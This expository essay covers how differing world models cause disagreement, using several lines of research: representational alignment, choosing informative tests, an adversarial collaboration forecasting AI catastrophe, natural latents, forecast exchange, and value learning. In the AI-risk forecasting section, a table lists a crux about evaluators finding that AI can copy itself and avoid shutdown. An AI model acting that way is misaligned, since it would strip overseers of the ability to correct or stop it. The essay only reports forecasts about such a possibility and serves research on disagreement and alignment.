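People with different models can also give similar answers. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues separate divergence, the distance between two people's judgments, from misalignment, a difference in how they represent what they are judging. For a yes-or-no question, divergence is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. After ten successes in a row, for example, an observer who tracks a constant rate might give another success a probability of 0.92, and one who tracks the last outcome might give it 0.91. Their divergence is only 0.01, although they would react very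 differently to a failure.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking people how similar things are. The results show their representational alignment, the degree to which they treat the same things as similar or different. Take three records:

- A: SSSSSFFFFF
- B: SFSFSFSFSF
- C: SSSSSSSSFF

The buyer counts successes, so she considers A and B alike because each has five. The repairer looks for changes, so he considers A and C alike because each has a single switch. If a similar pair scores 1 and the others score 0, her scores for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 1, 0 and 0, and his are 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between their scores is −0.5, while perfect alignment would give 1. A real study would use many more items and finer ratings.

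Oktar and colleagues use vaccine mandates to show that either divergence or misalignment can occur without the other. Two people may agree that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about mandates because only one of them trusts academic research. Two others may disagree about whether vaccines come from scientists or from profit-seeking companies, yet both support a mandate because each trusts the institution she has in mind. In the first case, the measured beliefs are aligned because the measurement left out trust. A finding that two people are aligned therefore covers only what the researcher asked about.

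One answer is enough to reveal divergence, but finding misalignment takes many answers. In another example from Oktar and colleagues, a bank employee deciding whether to trust an adviser's loan recommendations can ask for recommendations across the whole range of credit scores and see whether they rise or fall with the score. Even experienced people find this kind of inference hard. Research they cite found that teachers were fairly good at tracking which facts a student lacked, but much worse at recognising a mistaken model, such as one in which the lungs play no special part in the circulation of blood.

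The paper explains why giving both sides the same facts, a common strategy in science communication, sometimes fails. It is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often misalignment causes disagreements in practice.

### Choosing an observation on which the models differ

Once people know that their models differ, they can look for evidence that favours one of them. The best observation is one for which the models make clearly different predictions. The last-outcome model and the model with one change give similar probabilities of success on trial 11 (1/6 and 1/7), so a success there would favour the first by only 7 to 6. If trial 11 succeeds, trial 12 is a much better test, because the probabilities of success are then 5/7 and 1/4. A success on trial 12 would favour the last-outcome model by 2.9 to 1, and a failure would favour the model with one change by 2.6 to 1.

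One can compare tests before running them by calculating how much information each should give about which model is right. If the two models are equally plausible and give success probabilities of p₁ and p₂, the expected information is

H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂))/2

Here H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Trial 11 should give about 0.0008 bits. After a success, trial 12 should give about 0.16 bits, roughly 200 times as much.

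But both models predict that trial 11 will probably fail, so the chance of reaching that better test is only about 15%. Watching two more trials should therefore give less than 0.03 bits in total. Suppose instead that the repairer can force one success by turning the machine over by hand. On the last-outcome model, this puts the machine back in its good state, so the next trial has a 5/7 chance of success. On the other model, a forced success is no evidence that the machine works, so the chance stays at 1/7. The next trial should then give about 0.26 bits, roughly ten times as much as watching two trials without intervening.

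Astronomers faced a similar choice of observations. Those who placed the earth at the centre of the universe expected the stars to look the same size all year, because they thought the stars were fairly close and always equally far away. Those who placed the sun at the centre expected the same thing, because they thought the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference. More observations of most stars would not have helped. The phases of Venus were more useful, because the two kinds of model predicted different phases.

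Good tests can be hard to find because people with rival worldviews often make their strongest predictions about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that there is a quick route to general intelligence, while Christiano relies more on measured trends in technology. But Yudkowsky considers many AI benchmarks uninformative and makes no unusual predictions about them, so steady progress on those benchmarks doesn't count much against his view. Each can have a good record on the events his own view covers without the two ever having predicted the same event. To arrange a fair bet, they first have to find a measurable event about which both views imply something definite.

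### Two months of argument about AI risk

People on opposite sides can also search for such tests together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report an attempt to do this on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

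The project followed a 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had discussed several threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's minds much. Some critics thought the two groups hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments.

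Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued online and in video calls, and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

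Each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its supporters, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The sceptics did not simply care less about catastrophe, either. Many found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Part of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar median probabilities of 30% and 40%.

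The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers were expected to change people's forecasts the most. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives median answers for four of these, with each group's forecast of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

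| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Progress on technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
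| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The first event, evaluators finding the dangerous abilities, was the best crux for bringing the sides together. Learning whether it happened should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. If it did happen, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely.

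Mathematics partly explains why the expected changes were small. Like Alice, a forecaster should expect her future probabilities to average out at her present one. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ending above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question were expected to remove most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The researchers also asked about cruxes one at a time, so they could not tell how much several surprising events together would change people's forecasts.

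The answers in the table give some clues about the cause. Events that mattered a lot to one group often made no difference to the other, as you would expect if the groups had different causal models of how a catastrophe would happen. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations and relied more on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure representations or weights separately, and their participants were a small group chosen because they disagreed.

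Past accuracy doesn't yet show whether to trust superforecasters or specialists more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

### Asking people instead of imagining their view

Outside such projects, people rarely check why they disagree, because they think they already know. People tend to believe that they see the world as it is, which is called naive realism, and so assume that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. This can also make disagreement easy to dismiss. In earlier research that Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues cite, about 90% of people did not question their views when they thought about how others in society disagreed with them.

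How strongly people feel they disagree is a poor guide to why they disagree. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how true they thought three statements about science, religion, politics or morality were. Participants then saw ratings the researchers had generated for 12 other people and said how much they disagreed with each person.

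A statistical model predicted people's answers much better when it included how extreme their own views were as well as the gap between the two ratings. People with extreme views gave answers closer to the ends of the scale, so some gaps felt larger to them than to people with moderate views. Including extremity also improved predictions of whether participants would see the other person as biased, cold or incompetent. Participants saw only the other person's rating, so they were judging that person's reasoning without having seen any of it.

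Trying harder to imagine the other person's point of view doesn't seem to solve the problem. In 2018 the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone else's perspective helps them understand that person. The tasks included spotting fake smiles and lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people expected perspective-taking to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall, and sometimes more confident. It led people to rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views through conversation, but not when they only imagined them.

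These experiments tested people's understanding of feelings, tastes and opinions, which are easier to report than a world model. Few people can describe their own habits of attention, and two people may use the same word for different concepts. Asking about particular cases avoids some of this difficulty. The repairer and an observer who tracks the last outcome might both call the machine "broken", but they would answer differently if asked what they would expect after one more success.

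## When one world model can be translated into another

Translation between two representations can work in one direction and fail in the other. Someone who kept the whole record SSSSSFFFFF can give the buyer her count by adding up the successes. But the buyer can't recover the record from her count, because five successes in ten trials fits 252 different records. If she considers them equally likely, she would need about 8 more bits (log₂ 252) to pick out the right one.

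### What a translation loses

Takahashi describes communication using an alignment map, Φ. It takes the sender's state representation T and produces a version T′ that suits the receiver:

T′ = Φ(T | receiver's profile)

The profile covers what the receiver tends to notice and how she divides up what she observes. On this account, she has understood the sender if she can process T′ with her own world model and, where necessary, use it to explore revising that model. She needn't share his representation or accept his conclusion. The buyer could understand "it worked, and then it stopped", lower her forecast for trial 11, and still buy the machine because she expects the repair to be cheap.

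People can also use the same words without understanding each other. In one of Takahashi's examples, someone complains that an institution is incoherent. One listener hears an attack on her sincerity and another thinks the problem is the phrasing, so neither has a representation of the incoherence to work with. Shared values don't guarantee understanding either. A machine-learning engineer and a clinical psychologist may both care about people's long-term well-being, but the engineer represents it as measurable behaviour and the psychologist as a relationship of trust and responsibility.

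Some of what the sender knew may not survive the translation. Transformation loss is the information about the sender's target Y that disappears:

ΔI = I(T;Y) − I(T′;Y)

Suppose the repairer wants to convey whether the machine was working at the end, so his target is the result of trial 10. If we assume for simplicity that all 1,024 possible records are equally likely, the full record carries 1 bit of information about trial 10 and the count carries 0.08 bits on average. Translating the record into a count therefore loses an average of 0.92 bits. The same translation would have lost nothing if his target had been the number of successes. The loss depends on the count, since a count of five leaves trial 10 completely uncertain, while a count of ten would have settled it.

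Takahashi calls the formula only "an orientation marker" at this stage, and it needs refining. A reversible recoding loses nothing, although some loss is described in the accompanying text as unavoidable. For example, the robot that stored the sum and difference of the cup's and knife's positions could recover both positions exactly. The loss can even be negative if the receiver adds her own knowledge, such as what she saw in trial 10.

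A bigger problem is that the formula measures whether the information is present, not whether the receiver can use it. If the repairer sent the buyer an encrypted copy of the record, the transformation loss would be zero, but she couldn't understand it without the key. A low loss is therefore not enough for understanding in Takahashi's sense, which also requires that the receiver can process the message.

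### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that a translation exists without knowing the other agent's model. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables. Alice wants to know whether someone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers.

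Two conditions on a latent variable Λ matter here. The first is mediation. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can find the temperature by measuring any reasonably large region, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

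If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable provably determines Alice's. For example, one die has only the faces 1, 2 and 3, and another has only 4, 5 and 6. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. Alice's latent variable is which die was picked. Given the die, the rolls are independent, and either roll reveals the die, so both conditions for a natural latent hold.

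Suppose some value of Bob's latent variable left both dice possible. In his model, the rolls are independent given that value, so he would give some probability to a low roll followed by a high one. But Alice gives that sequence a probability of zero, and she and Bob make the same predictions. Every value of Bob's variable must therefore determine which die it was, even if he has never thought about there being two dice. The general argument likewise relies on the fact that two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither varies.

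Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use either roll as his latent variable. Either satisfies mediation, because once he knows one roll, he can learn nothing more about it from the other. If Alice wants Bob's variable to determine hers whatever he chooses, she must be able to work hers out from either roll alone.

The redundancy condition excludes many of the hidden causes that people argue about. When Charlie reported only heads, no number of reports could show whether the coin always landed heads or he was leaving out the tails. The cause of his reports therefore fails the condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that someone else's model contains it. The theorem also does not cover the dispute over whether a part wore out or someone switched off the power, if all anyone sees is more failures.

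### A loaded die

Ordinary observations rarely settle a latent variable completely, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's variable, in bits, that remains after seeing only one of the observations (or the larger figure, if the two differ). Let ε_med measure how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation. Someone who knows Bob's variable is then left with an uncertainty about Alice's of at most

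ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and if loaded, it shows a six half the time. Someone rolls it in two batches, with results X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable is whether the die is loaded, which has 1 bit of entropy. The table is for the case where Bob's variable satisfies mediation perfectly.

| Rolls in each batch | Uncertainty left by one batch | Guaranteed limit on uncertainty, given Bob's variable |
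|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 10 | 0.41 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 100 | At most 0.0011 bits | At most 0.0022 bits |

With one roll per batch, the guarantee is useless, because nobody could be more than 1 bit uncertain about whether the die is loaded anyway. With a hundred rolls per batch, Bob's variable almost completely determines whether it is.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* considers a similar case in which Bob's model is a large neural network with messy internals. If a researcher finds a set of internal signals that mediates between the two batches, Alice can conclude that those signals encode her variable, possibly along with other things. If either batch alone is enough to estimate a set of signals, Alice's variable must contain almost all the information in them. Signals that meet both conditions are equivalent to Alice's variable, apart from how each model labels its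 values.

The die is harder to handle if its bias can take any value. With 500 rolls, we can estimate the chance of a six to within about two percentage points, so two batches of that size will give similar estimates. But no finite batch is enough to determine the bias exactly, so the formal redundancy condition can hold only for a rounded version of it. Wentworth and Lorell treat this die informally. They recommend dividing 1,000 rolls into two halves instead of treating each roll as a separate observation, because their error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

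Their numerical example avoids the problem by asking a yes-or-no question. Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. She begins by treating every bias as equally likely. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in Carol's first batch. The actual figure is about 0.04, so the bound is loose but still useful.

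### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but Bob may not think in her terms. If his latent variable is the first hundred rolls, anyone could use it to work out whether the die is loaded, but Bob may have no concept of a loaded die. The theorem also doesn't provide the translation or limit how long it might take to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

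Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, some fact must be readable from each observation and account for the whole connection between them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* therefore presents natural latents as a low-level tool, and suggests that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more complicated structures built from several of them. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two observations, but they can have learned from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world.

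The mathematics is also still developing. Some versions of the theory allow a latent variable to include random noise, so that no observation determines it exactly. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to prove that whenever such a variable exists, a noise-free one exists that is nearly as good. A step in the original proof, from August 2025, was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

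### When predictions only nearly match

The approximate theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, shows that agents with nearly identical predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, may not have nearly equivalent natural latents.

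Suppose someone sends a file of a million random bits, X₁, through a cable, and X₂ comes out. Alice thinks the cable copies the file perfectly, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, to the output being unrelated random bits. Bob thinks the output is unrelated random bits, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to perfect copying.

Alice's natural latent is the million-bit file itself. Bob's is empty, because he sees almost no connection to explain. Each satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other. With a longer file and a smaller doubt, the gap between the latent variables can become exponentially larger than the divergence.

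The example rules out the hoped-for theorem, but it is less worrying for two agents who have both learned from experience. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but Alice and Bob make opposite predictions about whether the output will match the input, so using the cable once would settle the matter. If the file came out intact, Bob would become practically certain that the cable works, and if it didn't, Alice would give up her view. The post suggests that the measure may be at fault, since the two kinds of cable are intuitively very different.

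Readers of the post raised the related objection that a small amount of evidence sometimes ought to transform a person's concepts, as when one clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. They also suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each incompatible theory and assign probabilities to the theories, rather than form a single set for a mixture of them. Bob would then already have the concept of a cable that copies files, and could understand Alice even while thinking she was almost certainly wrong.

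A later addition to the post offers a partial fix, which is to build each agent's latent variable by redrawing every observation at random, given the others. In the cable example, the two variables still differ by about a million bits in how much information they convey, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value would imply. The post proves a general bound for such variables, but calls it mediocre because it weakens as the number of observations grows.

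### Exchanging forecasts

Most people who need to understand each other don't yet make the same predictions. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) studies what happens when such people tell each other their forecasts. Each person's model contains only some of the variables that affect an event. She knows exactly how often the event happens for every combination of the variables in her model, as if she had an unlimited record of past cases.

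The people announce their forecasts at the same time, update on what they hear, and repeat. If everyone's model included all the variables and everyone announced honestly, they would come to agree, much as in Aumann's theorem. But Mailath and Samuelson's reasoners use other people's forecasts only to work out the values of variables in their own models.

One of their abstract examples could describe a car that fails inspection if at least two of its four brake pads are worn. The two front pads tend to wear together. Both are worn with probability 3/8, neither with probability 3/8, and each is the only worn one with probability 1/8. The same is true of the rear pads, independently of the front ones. A mechanic who knows that all four pads matter checks one front pad and one rear pad, finds both worn, and says the car is certain to fail.

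The owner thinks only the rear pads matter. She checked the rear pad that the mechanic didn't and found it in good condition, so she gave failure a probability of 44%. She can learn from his forecast without knowing how he reasons, because in past cases the rear pad he checked was worn whenever he was certain of failure. He is certain now, so she infers that this one is worn too. But in her record, cars with exactly one worn rear pad fail 5/8 of the time, so she raises her forecast only to 62.5%. She has learned everything from him that her model can represent. Someone in her position who knew that the front pads mattered would have raised the forecast to 100%.

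The buyer is in a similar position if her model contains only the count. She already knows the count, so she learns nothing about it from the repairer's forecast of 0.20 for trial 11, and her own forecast stays at 0.50.

Averaging people's forecasts may not help either. Suppose bolts and nuts each come from factory A or B, all four combinations are equally likely, and parts usually fit if they come from the same factory. One person's model includes only the bolt's factory, and another's only the nut's. The probabilities come from another of Mailath and Samuelson's abstract examples.

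| Bolt | Nut | True chance of a fit | Forecast from the bolt | Forecast from the nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 87.5% | 50% | 56% |
| A | B | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | 25% | 56% | 56% |
| B | B | 87.5% | 56% | 50% |

The true chance is never between the two forecasts, so no average of them can be right. Neither person learns anything from the other, because each considers the other's part irrelevant. But the forecasts together reveal both factories, so someone who knew that the combination mattered could hear "50%" and "56%" and correctly conclude that the chance of a fit is 87.5%. Neither forecaster has the model needed to do this. Mailath and Samuelson prove that such failures are common when people's models don't overlap and each leaves out something that matters.

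Better information can even make communication worse. Suppose a farmer asks an adviser how likely his crop is to fail. She thinks temperature matters and rainfall doesn't, but at first she can observe only rainfall, so she uses it to estimate the temperature. The farmer can therefore infer the rainfall from her forecast, and he knows that the effect of rainfall depends on which seed he has sown. Once she can measure the temperature directly, rainfall no longer affects her forecast, so he can't learn about the rainfall from it. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, the person in the farmer's position has exactly the right probability in four of eight possible situations before his adviser learns more, and in none of them afterward.

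### How much the models must share

Mailath and Samuelson also find conditions under which exchanging forecasts brings people close to agreement. One is that their models would give highly correlated forecasts if each person knew the value of every variable in her own model. Such models may amount to the same model in different languages, even if they share no variables. For example, an investor who tracks a company's sales and one who tracks its deliveries could understand each other well if sales and deliveries almost always moved together.

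People's forecasts also become close if their models keep expanding and eventually cover the same variables. Only a limited number of variables can affect the event much, and each of these eventually ends up in everyone's model or in nobody's. The forecasts can still become close even if each person's model always contains many variables that the others lack.

To forecast accurately, people in a large group need a common way of interpreting information more than they need the same information. Their average forecast can be close to the truth even when each person has observed very little. This mainly requires that enough people have models that include the important variables, but their forecasts must also reveal enough of what they have observed. The people with good models then learn what the others know, and they outweigh those with bad models without persuading them. If most people's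 models leave out important variables, the average can stay wrong however much information the group has.

These results assume that people never change their models, which makes disagreement more persistent than it has to be. The car's owner might well ask the mechanic why he is so sure and learn that front pads matter. But the assumption is plausible. Mailath and Samuelson point to Giacomini, Skreta and Turén's study of 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for 2007 to 2014. The forecasters appeared to update roughly as Bayesians but with different models, and they mostly kept their models and their disagreements, especially outside crisis years.

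### Whether capable learners converge anyway

Wentworth and Lorell think learners largely arrive at similar representations without trying to, which would make translation much easier. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Researchers find signs of human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can sometimes successfully merge parts of different networks.

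Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that model either well should end up modelling that world.

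Natural latents suggest one reason to expect translation to be possible. Any variable that accounts for the connection between two observations must contain the natural latent, if there is one. A learner with limited capacity therefore has reason to store the natural latent and little else. A learner that must cope with missing or faulty inputs also has reason to track it, because more than one observation reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell offer these arguments as intuitions, not theorems about how networks learn.

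Evidence from networks trained with different random seeds is mixed. Larger language models came to agree faster than smaller ones, but copies of BERT that did equally well on ordinary sentences differed widely on misleading ones. A proof shows that LeJEPA networks must recover the same latent variables, but only under strong assumptions about the data.

Two networks can both predict well and still have dissimilar representations. Suppose two networks sort pictures into cats and dogs, and each stores one number per picture, the natural logarithm of the odds it gives that the picture shows a cat. For pictures of cats, one network stores 20 if the cat is outdoors and 10 if it is indoors. The other stores 20 if the cat is black and 10 otherwise. A 10 means a probability of 99.995% and a 20 means almost exactly 100%, so the networks' predictions for any picture of a cat differ by less than 0.005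 percentage points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most 0.0006 bits.

But if colour and location are unrelated, knowing the number that one network stores for a cat does not help predict the number that the other stores. Doubling all the stored values would make the networks' predictions even closer and their representations even further apart. Making more predictions of the same kind would not expose this difference, although it would for the owners of the cable. The networks share only the distinction between cats and dogs, which their task required.

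Representations can also look different when translating between them is easy, so a low score for representational alignment doesn't show that translation is impossible. Suppose one network stores the positions of a cup and a knife in metres, while another stores the cup's position in millimetres and the knife's in metres. If later parts of each network account for the units, their predictions can be identical, and multiplying or dividing the cup's position by 1,000 converts one representation into the other. But in the second network, how similar the representations of two scenes are depends almost entirely on where the cup is. A researcher who compared which scenes had similar representations in each network could therefore find little alignment between them.

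Engineers face this problem when they want AI models to exchange internal representations directly instead of writing messages to each other. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can do this because they share a representation space, but that the spaces of separately trained models may not be aligned even if the models have the same architecture. A system that connects such models has to allow for differences in their learned coordinates. Written messages avoid that difficulty, but a model that summarises what it has seen may leave out details the other needs. Forwarding the original evidence avoids that loss, but the receiving model then has to interpret it for itself.

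## Understanding between people and AI systems

The buyer and the repairer watched the same ten trials, but people and AI systems seldom share their observations so fully. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read, but it has never lifted a heavy box. Takahashi points out that an AI system can find patterns across millions of medical records that no single clinician would see, but it does not receive many of the bodily signals people rely on. Differences in data therefore add to differences in targets, representations and update priorities.

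Suppose an AI system sees the record SSSSSFFFFF and reasons as the repairer does, but has learned from thousands of similar machines that only one in a hundred changes during a ten-trial test. The record favours a change by 13 to 1 for both of them. This raises the repairer's probability of a change from 50% to 93%, but the system's from 1% to only about 12%. Their answers differ only because of what each had seen before, though someone comparing the answers might think they reasoned differently.

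### Inferring what someone wants

One way for an AI system to learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from what they do. The system considers various reward functions R, each a guess about how much different outcomes are worth to the person. It then updates on the person's behaviour, ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The usual methods of calculating the likelihood P(ζ | R) assume that the person knows how the situation works and mostly chooses the best action. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, object that people often plan with an incomplete construal of the situation. For example, someone standing in a bike lane may not have noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes she has would have to conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

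In the main example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Suppose that when she thinks she can reach both, she has a 90% chance of choosing the one she prefers. On her first trip, the bakery is easy to reach, and she goes there. On the next two trips, the only way to the bakery is through a building that looks locked but isn't, and she goes to the restaurant.

An observer who assumes she knows about the building gives this behaviour a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. If the observer initially considered both preferences equally likely, the probability they assign to her preferring the bakery is now 10%.

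Rane and colleagues' solution is to infer the construal, T̃, together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

There are now four possibilities. If Alice doesn't know about the building, she will go to the restaurant on the last two trips no matter what she prefers.

| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the building | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
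| Doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If all four were equally likely at first, the observer now thinks it 83% likely that she prefers the bakery and 92% likely that she doesn't know about the building.

This result depends on the first trip. If the observer saw only trips on which the bakery seemed out of reach, two explanations would fit equally well: she prefers the bakery but doesn't know the way, or she doesn't know the way and prefers the restaurant anyway. After many such trips, the observer would be back near 50%. Allowing for construals therefore removes a confident mistake but creates a new case of non-identifiability, which only a different kind of observation can resolve.

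Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving through three mazes, where some walls had gaps that were easy to miss. The two methods did about equally well when the simulated people knew about the gaps. When they didn't, and the goal they preferred was often behind a wall, the standard method was wrong with high confidence, while the joint method was right.

The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions explained that some people might not notice the gaps, and the researchers asked about this after each set of routes. The experiment therefore shows that people can take a construal into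 account when someone suggests it, but not that they do so unprompted.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an AI system's plans can be if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ d × γR_max / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest reward available in one step, γ is the discount factor, and d measures how far the construal differs from the real situation, from 0 to 2. Mistaking a gap for a wall makes d equal to 2. With γ = 0.9, the formula allows a difference of 180 times R_max. But no two plans in such a task can differ by more than 20 times R_max, so the formula is informative only for small mistakes, not for ones as large as Alice's.

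In the mazes, the researchers knew in advance which feature people might miss. Real situations have too many features to list. If people don't apply for financial support, for example, they may not want it, may not know they are eligible, or may not understand the form. It often makes sense to ask them why. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who consider only some features of a task when they show a robot how to do it. It simulates demonstrators for each combination of features they might attend to, and records how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when he doesn't. If someone carries a cup at many different heights, he probably wasn't thinking about height. He may not care about it, or he may have forgotten that the cup could spill, and his movements alone don't reveal which.

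An AI system can also misread a person's values by leaving out what she expects her actions to achieve. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A system that represents only how much she values each outcome will learn that she values being vaccinated. To learn that she values being free of flu, it must also represent her belief that the vaccine prevents flu.

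An AI system can also misunderstand what a person is trying to work out. Takahashi imagines someone who asks about a medical ethics problem twice, first as if the patient were a member of her own family and later in terms of consistent rules for institutions. A system that assumes she has one fixed set of preferences will treat the difference as inconsistency, although she has asked two different questions.

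### Extending values to new cases

Once an AI system has learned how someone feels about a few actions, it has to work out how they would feel about other actions. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied how well a system does this depending on its representational alignment with the person.

Suppose a household robot has received a score of −2 for taking a child's sweets and −2 for taking a neighbour's bicycle. It gives these two actions a similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical. It has never taken a wallet. If it gives that action a similarity of s to each of the others, a standard method (Gaussian process regression) predicts a score of

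s × (−2 − 2) / (1 + 0.5)

With s = 0.6, the prediction is −1.6, so the robot has good reason not to take a wallet. With s = 0.1, the prediction is only −0.27, and the robot may have to take one to find out how people feel about it.

Wynn and colleagues first tested this with simulated actions and scores. The more they corrupted a learner's similarity judgments, the more immoral actions it took. Learners with badly corrupted judgments did worse than one that used no similarity judgments and learned about each action separately.

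In a later experiment, 20 language models judged the similarity of 50 real descriptions of actions, and a simple learner used each model's judgments. The learner practised on 25 of the actions, with scores based on people's moral ratings, and was then tested on the other 25. Learners with more human-like similarity judgments chose better actions in both stages. As the theory predicted, the similarities between practised and new actions mattered more than those among the practised actions.

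The pattern held for most of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like judgments did not significantly help with new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is acting. The most useful kind of similarity also depends on the target. In a control test where the score was the length of the description, similarity in length was more useful than human-like similarity.

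The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to how human-like current models are. The learners also had to match average ratings from American internet users, and an individual may group actions differently from the average. Marti and colleagues similarly found several versions of the same animal concept among people.

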